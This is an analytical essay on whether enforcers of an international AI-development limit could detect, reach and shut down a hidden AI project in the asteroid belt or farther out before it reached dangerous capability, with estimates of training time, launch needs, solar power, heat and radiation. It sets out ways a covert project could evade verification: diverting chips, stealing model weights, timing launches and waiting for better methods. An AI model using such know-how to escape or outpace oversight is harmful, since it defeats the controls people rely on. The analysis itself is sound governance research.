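# Rogue AI Projects in Space: Development Speed Against the Time Enforcers Need to Arrive

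## The question, the distances and the terms

Several groups of researchers want governments to limit how capable AI systems may become, at least for some years. Such a limit needs enforcers who watch for violations and can stop them. They could reach almost any site on Earth within a day or two. Sites far from Earth would take longer to reach, so a developer who wanted to break the limit might choose to work at one. The question is whether enforcers could learn of such a project, agree on a response, travel to it and shut it down before it produced the kind of AI the limit is meant to prevent. The scenario is hypothetical, since no one runs an AI data centre beyond Earth orbit and no international limit on AI development is in force.

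Suppose, though, that in some later decade a coalition of states does enforce a limit, and astronomers notice an asteroid between Mars and Jupiter giving off more heat than sunlight accounts for. Further observations point to an undeclared power plant and a hall full of AI chips, about 300 million km away. The astronomers cannot tell from the heat whether the chips started running last month or three years ago. The chips keep running while analysts rule out a harmless explanation and governments, some of which may object, decide what to do. A spacecraft may have to wait on the ground until Earth and the asteroid are in suitable positions before it makes the crossing, and the chips will still be running when it arrives, until a person or machine stops them.

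### The test

A *hidden project* is an effort to build AI beyond an agreed limit without the enforcers' knowledge. *Dangerous capability* is the level of AI ability that the limit exists to prevent, such as the ability to do AI research without people. *Interdiction* means stopping a project by outside action, whether by signal (such as a radio command that shuts down the chips), by force (such as a missile) or by taking control of the site.

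The *development time*, P, runs from the start of a hidden project to dangerous capability. It covers everything the developers have to do, including shipping the equipment out and building a power supply before any AI work begins. On the enforcers' side there are five stretches of time:

- D, detection: from the project's start until the enforcers notice it
- C, decision: from first notice to an order to act, including the time they spend making sure
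- W, waiting for a launch
- J, the journey
- S, stopping the work after arrival

Interdiction is in time if

D + C + W + J + S < P

As an invented example, let P be 60 months. If detection takes 20 months, the decision 6, the wait for a launch 9, the journey 18 and the shutdown 1, the enforcers finish at month 54, six months early. If detection takes 30 months, they finish at month 64, four months late. To finish in time, they need D to be smaller than P − (C + W + J + S), which is 26 months here. If the journey is long enough, this limit is negative, and enforcers coming from Earth would arrive too late even if they knew of the project on its first day.

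The sum treats the stages as consecutive, but they can overlap. Governments could launch a spacecraft while they were still arguing, and call it off if the alarm proved false. The stages also affect one another. Good launch dates for a distant body come only at intervals, so an extra month of debate may not delay the launch at all, or may delay it by a whole cycle. If the enforcers can act by radio, W disappears and J shrinks to the travel time of a signal.

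The enforcers also do not know when the project began. When they detect a site, they have to guess how much of P has already passed. They would therefore have only probabilities for both sides of the inequality, and a careful government would want a wide margin.

### Why anyone would enforce a limit

The motive is fear of losing control of AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody can set or check the goals of AI systems built with present methods, and that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could therefore disempower or kill everyone. They worry most about AI that can do AI research, because such systems might improve their successors within months or a few years. On this view, a partial limit achieves little. They estimate that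 if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without policing anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Many people reject the premise, but for those who accept it, one successful violator anywhere is enough to defeat the agreement.

Scher and colleagues belong to the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In November 2025 they proposed a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's individual arithmetic steps) and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could gather chips with more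 combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. At an H100's rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years of continuous work to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. States would also restrict research into better training methods. They would first use diplomacy and sanctions against violators and could escalate to disrupting the work directly.

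One passage of the MIRI proposal, on "breakout time", comes close to the test above. A country that broke the agreement while AI chips still existed might build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to intervene. If the chips and the chip factories were gone, the same country might need a decade or more. Scher and colleagues still choose to let the chips exist and to rely on strong verification and political will. That is a judgement about P and D for a world in which J is close to zero. They write of the danger from anyone who builds superintelligence "anywhere on earth", and their main argument does not consider a developer who has left Earth.

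The other detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published in July 2026. Its writers call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through what Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes as a "verified slowdown". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both governments take joint control of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI ability step by step, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds while researchers work on making stronger systems safe.

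The longer a restriction lasts, the more time a rogue developer has to set up in space. If Plan A ended on schedule in 2040, a rogue developer would have little time to set up in the asteroid belt with anything like present rockets. MIRI's halt could last long enough for a real space industry to grow up under it. But the difference may be smaller than it looks, because Plan A permits very able AIs and expects them to push yearly economic growth into double or even triple digits, which could bring heavy transport beyond Earth early. Plan A would also confine that growth to closely monitored zones, which ought to make it harder to leave unnoticed.

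Neither plan is near adoption. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but that this would not affect the two countries' competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 21 November a United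 Nations conference on autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject, closed without binding rules. Delegates agreed to two more years of talks, in what a critic in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) counted as the fourteenth year of talking.

### The distances

Astronomers measure distances in the solar system in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the average distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km. The planets circle the Sun at different speeds, so their distances from Earth keep changing. Mars is about seven times as far away at its farthest as at its nearest.

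| Region | Distance from the Sun (AU) | Distance from Earth | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | 1 | a few hundred km to about 36,000 km for most satellites | satellites, space stations |
| Moon | 1 | about 384,000 km (0.0026 AU) | rock and dust, some ice near the poles |
| Mars | 1.5 | 0.4 to 2.7 AU | a cold planet with thin air |
| Asteroid belt | about 2.1 to 3.3 | about 1.1 to 4.3 AU | over a million rocky bodies wider than 1 km |
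| Jupiter | 5.2 | about 4 to 6.5 AU | a giant planet with many moons |
| Saturn | 9.5 | about 8 to 11 AU | a giant planet with rings and many moons |
| Uranus | 19 | about 17 to 21 AU | an icy giant |
| Neptune | 30 | about 29 to 31 AU | the outermost planet |
| Kuiper belt | about 30 to 50 | about 29 to 51 AU | icy bodies, Pluto among them |
| Oort cloud | a few thousand to perhaps 100,000 | practically the same | icy bodies that astronomers infer from the paths of comets |

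The distances increase very unevenly from row to row. All the planets orbit within about 30 AU of the Sun, while the Oort cloud begins at a hundred times that distance or more. It may extend more than a third of the way to the nearest star, which is about 268,000 AU away. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has travelled roughly 170 AU since 1977.

Two sites in the middle of the asteroid belt, on opposite sides of the Sun, are more than 5 AU apart, but neither is ever more than about 3.7 AU from Earth. An enforcer with a base in the belt may therefore be worse placed than one on Earth.

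No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart over the surface, a distance an airliner at 900 km/h would cover in 22 hours. The asteroid in the opening case is 15,000 times as far away. On Earth, J therefore adds little to the total, and most of the enforcers' time goes into noticing and deciding. Proposals for verification assume that inspectors can reach a site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, for example, includes inspectors who visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Governments can refuse entry, and a well-armed one can enforce its refusal. Scher and colleagues name countries outside the agreement and secret state-backed projects inside it as two main threats. Both arise from power and secrecy rather than distance, so quick travel does not remove them.

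The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* recalls the centuries when orders travelled by runner and ship and could arrive after the facts had changed. "Law has always been a function of reach," it argues, and beyond the Moon, where even a message takes minutes or hours, jurisdiction "begins to decay with distance". This seems right in general, but it combines sending a command with sending an inspector, which the test treats separately. A radio command reaches the asteroid belt within an hour, while an inspector takes much longer. Whether a rule can be enforced there depends heavily on whether a command alone is enough, which the essay leaves open.

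### Who has written about it

Nobody seems to have published the whole comparison for sites across the solar system. The closest work is mostly about other places. Jordan Stone's essay of June 2025 concerns the risks of spreading to other stars. In August 2026 Forethought, a research nonprofit, published a proposal to put a monitor, or "nightwatchman", on every space probe. Plan A has a supplement on space, but Alexander describes its subject as how to divide up galaxies once superintelligence exists, which is a separate question from what a cheat might do in space beforehand. He adds that the team kept this material out of the main text for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington.

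More writers discuss Earth orbit, because companies now plan to put data centres there. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) says the main attraction is energy, because solar panels in the right orbits get stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on the ground. It also quotes Elon Musk's claim that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Anton Leicht has written about orbital data centres too, and Brookings has published a warning that firms such as SpaceX can exploit gaps in regulation whether or not the engineering works. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) asks who owns data once it leaves Earth. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) argues that the problem is the age of the governing law, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

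These are mostly questions about which government has authority over a machine whose owner is known. The treaty partly answers them: states are responsible for what their nationals do in space, and the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction over it. That helps with a company that has offices, customers and ground stations on Earth, where a court can reach them. A hidden project in the belt would have registered nothing, and an order against it would be useful only if enforcers could carry it out there before P ran out.

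## How long a hidden project needs to reach dangerous AI

The development time P depends mostly on what the developers have when they begin. If they have a copy of a finished dangerous model, they can run it within hours or days. If they have only a proven recipe, they must train the model, which could take anywhere from two weeks to several years, depending on their chips. If nobody has yet worked out how to build such a model, they must first do that research, which the few published estimates suggest would take years. These times exclude transport and construction.

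### Running a finished model

A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. A model with 3 trillion weights at one byte each would fit in the memory of 38 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. That is above MIRI's limit of 16 but still a very small installation. Developers who had tested the equipment beforehand could start the model within hours, and would probably spend some days finding faults.

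Whether there are dangerous weights to steal depends on the limit. Under MIRI's halt nobody could lawfully train a dangerous model, so a hidden project could get one only if the halt had already failed on Earth. Plan A is looser. By the mid-2030s its licensed data centres would be running AIs that could do AI research, and a thief with their weights would have dangerous capability at once. Astral Codex Ten describes the precautions: network links so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and searches of everyone who enters or leaves. If those precautions failed, enforcers would have only the time the thief spent travelling and setting up.

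Developers could also start from weaker models whose weights are already public. One reader of Plan A worried that newly published techniques might make such models dangerous. This would take some further training, but less than building a model from scratch.

### Training from a known recipe

A recipe here means the code, data and settings that produce a model of known ability. The time the developers need to carry it out is

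training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × effective speed of each chip)

Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so the examples here assume that an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, well under half its rated speed. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI hardware and training, still listed the run behind Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest on public record, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table applies the formula to that run, to one ten times as large, and to the run behind GPT-4 (2023), which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. It counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing power of one H100.

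| Chips (H100e) | GPT-4's run | Grok 4's run | Ten times Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 15 hours | 14.5 days | 145 days |
| 100,000 | 6 days | 145 days | 4.0 years |
| 10,000 | 61 days | 4.0 years | 40 years |

No known data centre holds a million H100e. The largest on Epoch AI's list, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 700,000, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. A project with 100,000 would match xAI's Colossus 1, the biggest site in September 2024. Epoch finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since then.

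The number of missing chips roughly limits the size of a hidden project. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them. It suggests that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. It judges that 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of that size, let alone one of 10,000. All three examples are therefore conceivable on Earth today, though the million-chip project would need to gather nearly every missing chip in one place.

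By the same formula, a project with 10,000 H100e would pass MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in three days. The 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored would need five years at the effective speed assumed here, or two years at their rated speed.

Published operation counts are uncertain. Many developers release too little information for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI infers some totals from models' test scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the Grok 4 figure were off by that much, the 10,000-chip project could take anywhere from 1.8 to 8.7 years.

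Nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model would take, and 5 × 10²⁶ is not a known threshold. Grok 4 does not do AI research without people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect it lacked improvements in method that other companies had made. Training runs of this size are also becoming common. In Epoch AI's data, the number of operations used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By extending such trends, Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the dangerous level is well beyond today's models, the right-hand column of the table may be more useful, and even its figures could be too low.

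### Waiting for better methods

A project with 10,000 chips has a better choice than a four-year run. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a developer who starts later can finish sooner. Assume that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year and that every improvement reaches the hidden project. If the developers wait w years before they start, they finish after

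w + 3.96 / 3ʷ years

If they start at once, the run takes 3.96 years. Waiting one year first cuts the total to 2.32 years, and waiting two years cuts it to 2.44. The shortest total is about 2.25 years, with a wait of about 1.3 years and an 11-month run. With threefold progress a year, waiting saves time only while the run would take longer than 11 months (1/ln 3 years), because after that each extra month of waiting shortens the run by less than a month. The 100,000-chip project's run would take only 145 days, so it would finish soonest by starting immediately.

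Ordinary AI companies face a similar choice. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and could reach a year around 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036. Epoch's researchers think longer runs are unlikely under present conditions. In a related calculation, Epoch AI counts cheaper hardware and growing budgets among the reasons to wait. New chips would be hard for a hidden project to get, so it could not rely on either, and its main reason to delay is the prospect of better methods.

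The size of the hidden project matters much less if the developers can wait like this. Halving the number of chips adds only about seven and a half months. If the dangerous model takes ten times as many operations as Grok 4, the 10,000-chip project finishes in about 4.3 years, instead of the 40 it would need without better methods. Removing half of a hidden project's chips would therefore gain an enforcer less time than the fixed-recipe formula suggests.

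These estimates assume that methods improve threefold a year, as they might in a busy and fairly open research field. If methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, the 10,000-chip project needs about 3.6 years at best, barely less than if it started at once. MIRI's proposal restricts research on training methods, which should slow improvement in this way, while Plan A keeps research going and makes it public. How fast outsiders publish better methods could affect a small hidden project's speed more than how many chips the enforcers miss.

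Experiments and failures add to the training time. Companies use a great deal of computing power to find out which training recipe works before they commit to a large run, as one of Transformer's interviewees explains. A hidden project that must wait anyway can run these experiments in the meantime. Over 1.3 years, 10,000 chips would supply about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, a third of Grok 4's total. The 100,000-chip project has no such waiting period. If its experiments needed as much computing as the final run, its 145 days would become 290.

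A failed run delays a project longer when methods aren't improving. If the 10,000-chip project's 11-month run produces something useless, the developers can repeat it in four months, because methods have improved about 2.7-fold in the meantime. Without new methods, developers who discover a flaw at the end of a four-year run need another four years to repeat it.

### When research remains to be done

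Plan A gives the most developed public estimate for a hidden project that must also make discoveries. It considers a Chinese government effort that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement begins, and estimates that the effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. Astral Codex Ten rounds the hidden share to 1.5% and reports that such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

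One branch of the scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalent chips, when the world has about 200 million. Those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in 29 days, but the project does not match the best human experts until about 2043, and it reaches superintelligence about a year later.

A reader was baffled that the covert project seems to need more than ten years to do about one year's work. The pause takes effect in early 2030, and in the version of the story where nobody slows down, companies reach superintelligence in 2031. The project would also have help, since Plan A makes nearly all research public and the technology from just before the pause would be widely known. The reader thought the secret team would only have to "finish the last mile".

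A defender of Plan A replied that computing power drives progress and the covert project would have very little. About half of the 200 million H100e would be used for AI research and development, so the covert team would have roughly one chip for every 200 in the open effort. The defender also granted that the answer depends on how many improvements in method leak to the hidden team. Plan A tries to limit this by having the licensed companies advance mainly through larger training runs, since a hidden team could copy published methods but would lack the chips for such runs.

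The reply seems right about the direction, but whether 200 times fewer chips means a decade depends on how the pace of research scales with computing power, which neither side specified. If the pace were proportional to computing power, a year's work would take the covert team 200 years. If it grew with the square root, the same work would take 14 years, and with the cube root just under six. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a game-theory model of a pause between two AI powers, assumes the square root. That would put the covert project's success at about 2044, almost exactly the scenario's date. The match is partly luck, since this calculation leaves out leaks and any change in either side's chips.

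Gan's equations allow a fuller estimate. He starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which a leading developer at full speed doubles its computing power every six months and takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A hidden project would have trouble adding chips. If it had the leader's starting number of chips and never added more, the same equations give 32 months. With a tenth of the leader's chips it would take about 8 years, and with a hundredth about 26. Gan stresses that his inputs are illustrative, so these estimates for a hidden project are at most illustrative too.

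Progress along that path speeds up as the AI becomes more helpful. With a fixed number of chips, the developers spend about three-quarters of the time on the first half of Gan's ability scale. Enforcers who found a hidden project halfway up the scale might think they had half of P left when they had only about a quarter.

Leaks can shorten the early part a great deal. Gan divides a follower's progress into its own research and what it learns from the leader. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while leaks close a fixed share of whatever gap is left. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in

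ln(1 + u) / δ months

where δ is the share of the gap that leaks close in a month, and u is the follower's progress from leaks divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower six months behind that needs 12 months to catch up, the case Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, implies a δ of about 0.13 and a u of about 3.9. Suppose it had a hundredth of the chips. On the square-root rule its own research would run ten times slower, u would rise to 39, and it would catch up in about 28 months. A hundredfold loss of chips would then little more than double the time.

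Leaks can only bring the follower up to what others already know. After that, the developers depend on their own research, with times like the 26 years above. The formula also overstates how much a tiny project gains from leaks, because many leaked methods are of little use without the chips to apply them. The time needed therefore depends mainly on how far the dangerous level lies above the best licensed AI. MIRI's halt would leave a wide gap, while Plan A's rising ceiling would leave a hidden project much less to discover for itself.

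### Disputes over Plan A's estimate

A single large discovery could make P much shorter. In the AI Futures Project's story, a company comes to think that it can build an AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. The work is public, so everyone notices at once, and the AI Futures Project comments that it would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects. A critic in the project's discussion thread thinks that such an advance will probably come and that superhuman AI might then run on modest hardware. The critic cites Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects a new kind of AI to replace today's and thinks that tens of thousands of groups could then build superintelligence from scratch. Another participant replied that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large-scale computing, but agreed that the disagreement was important. If the critic is right, the chip counts above are a poor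 guide, and P for a small project could fall from decades to months. Rules on publishing research would then matter more than anything enforcers could do to chips.

The opposite worry arises if the world dismantles its chip factories, as some of Plan A's critics favour. One of the plan's writers suggested that a covert project with 100,000 chips might improve its methods ten- or a hundredfold between 2030 and 2040 and then be a few years from automating AI research. That is a 1.3- to 1.6-fold improvement a year, far below the threefold rate in the waiting example. The slower rate is plausible for a small team that cannot draw on public research. The project would still be dangerous, because no one else would have comparable AI to counter it. The critic who had proposed dismantling the factories thought spies were more than 70% likely to discover the project. The critic also believed that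 most AI chips fail after about five years of use, which would hurt a decade-long project that could not replace them.

The AI Futures Project gives a covert project under 10% odds of winning in its scenario, since it would have to be both fast and undetected. A commenter under one of its posts sensibly objects that China might gain simply by slowing the United States down, so it could run a covert project that it expected to fail. The low odds of success may therefore be a poor guide to how often governments would try. The team calls its model a best guess, and its members had different intuitions about it.

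A Rodriguez and Cox podcast summary gives some support to the plan's claim that access to chips limits a covert project. According to the summary, about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones. But a hidden project only needs to reach dangerous capability before someone stops it, and a 30-year agreement gives a slow project plenty of time.

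P also shrinks as an agreement ages. In Gan's model, a country that secretly resumes work on the first day of a mutual pause needs 12 months to reach the other side's frozen frontier. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because its stock of chips kept growing while its AI stood still. The other side must detect the violation and respond before the violator catches up. Enforcers in space face the same kind of test, but in Gan's model the response is to restart one's own AI programme. An inspection system that detects violations within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

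The times Gan gives are for a country that uses all its own chips, so they are far too short for a project that relies on diverted ones. The trend still matters, because projects in space would probably start late in any agreement, and by then better chips and methods would have brought P down. Astral Codex Ten predicts that AIs which need city-sized data centres today may eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory, and therefore argues that such agreements would last a few decades at most.

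Gan also tests ways to slow a follower down. Halving the rate at which knowledge leaks lengthens the follower's time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Neither delay would be much help to an enforcer who needs years to reach a distant site.

### How much AI could shorten the last stage

AI that helps with research could shorten all these times. In Gan's model of the AI Futures Project's example, research at the end of the 18 months is ten times as fast as at the start with the same computing power, and the second half of the ability scale takes only three months. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, Forethought, 2025) estimates that once AI has completely taken over AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of ordinary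 progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

Most of that acceleration would come after P, which ends when the hidden project's AI can do research without people. Enforcers who arrive after that are too late, because their aim was to prevent the explosion. On Davidson and Houlden's estimate, enforcers who came six months late might well face a system already years ahead of the one they set out to stop, so they could not treat a narrow miss as nearly as good as success.

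Partial automation shortens P by speeding up the developers before they reach dangerous AI, but it is hard to tell how strong this effect already is. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page reports in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, AI programs that write and run code by themselves, has recently been doubling about every month. However, researchers can use far more AI without finishing their projects much sooner. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. Current AI assistance may therefore take months off a multi-year P, but there is little basis yet for cutting P to a fraction of its length.

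A small hidden project would also gain less from AI researchers than a large company would. The researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so a chip used for one is unavailable to the other. One reader of Plan A thought its 1.5 million hidden H100e would still be ample. On the common guess that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the project could simulate a mind at 100 times human speed, giving it 25 years of subjective time in three months. The reply was that this argument counts against rules that limit chips but let methods improve, since a covert project can copy methods. On the same guess, the three example projects could run about one human-speed researcher per chip, or 10,000 on the smallest. That would be a large staff for any company, but it would leave no chips for experiments.

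## What slows a project that is far from Earth

The training times in the last section start when a project has working chips and a power supply. A project in the asteroid belt begins with neither. Only factories on Earth make AI chips, so the builders have to launch them, fly them out, and set up power and cooling before the first calculation. All of this time counts towards P, so distance delays the project before it delays the enforcers.

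### The outward journey

P then has three parts: the builders' journey, the time they need to assemble the site (A) and the time for the AI work itself (T). Suppose the enforcers notice the project on the day it launches, and their journey takes as long as the builders' did. The two journeys cancel, and interdiction is in time if

C + W + S < A + T

The distance to the site no longer affects the outcome, which depends on whether the enforcers can decide, launch and shut the site down in less time than the builders take to assemble it and do the AI work.

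With the invented figures from the first section, enforcers need 34 months: 6 to decide, 9 waiting for a launch, 18 travelling and 1 stopping the work. Suppose the builders need the same 18 months to travel, 6 months for assembly, and the 145 days (about 5 months) that 100,000 H100e would take to repeat Grok 4's training run. P is then 29 months, so enforcers who react to the builders' launch finish five months late. Without the 9-month wait, they would have finished four months early. They had to wait because the builders chose a launch date that suited the positions of the planets, and the enforcers had to take the next one. If the enforcers' first sign of trouble is the heat of the chips starting up in month 24, they finish at month 58, which is 29 months late.

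The enforcers might also fly faster, since they have much less to carry than the project does. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts (MW). *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, estimates that a 575 kg SpaceX Starlink satellite generates about 28 kW. At that ratio, 140 MW takes 5,000 satellites weighing about 2,900 tonnes, or 15 flights of a rocket that carries 200 tonnes. Leicht puts the requirement at 250 launches per gigawatt of orbital data centre, or 35 for this project. The higher count is plausible, because the Starlink figure leaves out the AI chips and most of their cooling. Both counts cover only the trip to Earth orbit, and carrying the propellant to reach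 the belt would take more launches.

Few organisations could make that many heavy launches, and each launch is a chance to stop the project while its equipment is still on Earth. Leicht expects launch sites to become the main point of government control if AI computing moves to space, which would put the American agencies for spaceflight and communications in charge almost by accident. An agreement could put inspectors at every large launch site to check cargo for AI chips. Inspections would do little if the violator were the launch company or its host government. Leicht gives the example of Starbase, the Texas town where SpaceX builds and launches its largest rockets, whose mayor is a SpaceX executive.

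Checks at launch stop working once the builders can get chips without bringing them from Earth. Making chips in space seems a long way off, because the most advanced chip factories depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and on many very pure materials. A settlement would have to reproduce most of that supply chain. The rapid growth that Plan A expects might make chip production in space possible sooner.

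It seems more likely that lawful owners will ship chips out first, for a mine or a research station, and that someone will later divert them. P would then no longer include the builders' journey or most of the assembly. That leaves T, which is 145 days in the example and could be hours for a team with a stolen model. Leicht sees the same problem in Earth orbit, where governments would control "future launches over present deployments". An agreement that relied on launch checks would therefore also need to limit the computing power that lawful owners keep at distant sites.

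### Power

Sunlight spreads over a larger and larger sphere as it travels outward, so its strength falls with the square of the distance from the Sun. At 1 AU, a square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts. If solar cells turn 30% of that into electricity, the area needed at a distance of d AU is

area = 140 MW ÷ (0.30 × 1,361 W/m²) × d² = 0.34 km² × d²

| Place | Distance from the Sun (AU) | Sunlight (W/m²) | Solar array for 100,000 H100e (km²) |
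|---|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | 1 | 1,361 | 0.34 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 589 | 0.8 |
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 2.77 | 177 | 2.6 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 50 | 9.3 |
| Saturn | 9.5 | 15 | 31 |
| Uranus | 19.2 | 3.7 | 126 |
| Neptune | 30.1 | 1.5 | 311 |

These area estimates are optimistic. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a design study for large AI satellites, assumes cells of 20% to 27% efficiency. NASA's Juno probe, which reached Jupiter in 2016, generated a little under 500 watts there from about 60 m² of cells. At that output per square meter, the Jupiter array would cover about 17 km².

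The figures in the table are also for an array that always faces the Sun. An array on the surface of a rotating body would be in darkness about half the time, so the builders would need at least twice the area, and batteries. The Moon is the worst case among nearby sites because its night lasts two weeks. Running 140 MW through one lunar night would take about 50 gigawatt-hours of storage, or roughly 200,000 tonnes of present-day batteries. A few high ridges near the lunar poles get sunlight most of the time, which is one reason they attract interest.

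In the asteroid belt, a solar array of a few square kilometres would be enormous but conceivable. At Neptune, even an array weighing only 1 kg per square metre, very light by present standards, would weigh 311,000 tonnes, or about 1,550 loads for a 200-tonne rocket. Anyone building on that scale beyond Jupiter would almost certainly choose nuclear power. Reactors flown in space have produced at most about 5 kW of electricity, so the builders would need one 28,000 times as powerful, or many smaller ones. They would also need reactor fuel, which governments already guard more closely than chips.

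Newer chips reduce all these figures, and the newest could cut the power and the array size by more than half. Nvidia's reference data centre design allows about 2.5 kW per Rubin chip, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, and a Rubin does the work of several H100s.

Running a finished model takes far less power than training one. The 38 H100s that could hold a 3-trillion-weight model would draw about 53 kW, which at Ceres would take 1,000 m² of solar cells, about the area of four tennis courts. Power is therefore a serious obstacle to training a large model far from the Sun, but a minor one to running a stolen model anywhere inside Jupiter's orbit.

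### Heat

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. In a vacuum, no air or water can carry that heat away, so it has to leave as infrared radiation from large panels called radiators. Google's AI chips can give off more than 100,000 watts per square metre, while radiators shed about 300, according to ACS's *Pings in space*. At 300 watts per square metre, the 100,000-chip project would need 0.47 km² of radiator, which is larger than the solar array it would need at Earth's distance from the Sun.

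SpaceX plans much smaller radiators. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* lists a 110 m² radiator for a satellite that generates up to 250 kW. At its average load of 175 kW, 800 such satellites would supply the example's 140 MW with 0.09 km² of radiator. A surface gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a hotter radiator can be smaller. By this law, SpaceX's panels would have to run at about 80 °C if they radiate from both faces, which is close to the highest temperature that current chips tolerate.

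Unlike the solar array, the radiators don't need to be larger farther from the Sun. They work slightly better there because the Sun warms them less. But a nuclear reactor would give them more heat to shed. A reactor that turned 30% of its heat into electricity would have to produce 467 MW of heat to supply 140 MW of power, and the radiators would have to shed all 467 MW.

### Radiation

Fast particles from the Sun and deep space can flip bits in a chip or slowly wear it out. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured both effects by putting a Trillium TPU, a Google data-centre chip, in a proton beam. They estimate that a shielded chip in low Earth orbit would receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the dose expected over a five-year mission, and nothing failed permanently up to 15,000 rad. Wear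 would therefore not stop a project lasting a few years.

Errors are a bigger problem. The chip made a silent error, a wrong result with no warning, about once every 17 rad, or roughly nine times a year in orbit. That rate hardly matters to someone asking a model questions, but a training run on 100,000 chips with the same error rate would have a silent error every 36 seconds, or about 350,000 over the 145 days. Memory faults that the chip detected but could not repair came once every 44 rad, and each one halted the test. At that rate, one would occur somewhere on the site every minute and a half. Developers on Earth also have to deal with such faults, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that the effect on training needs further study.

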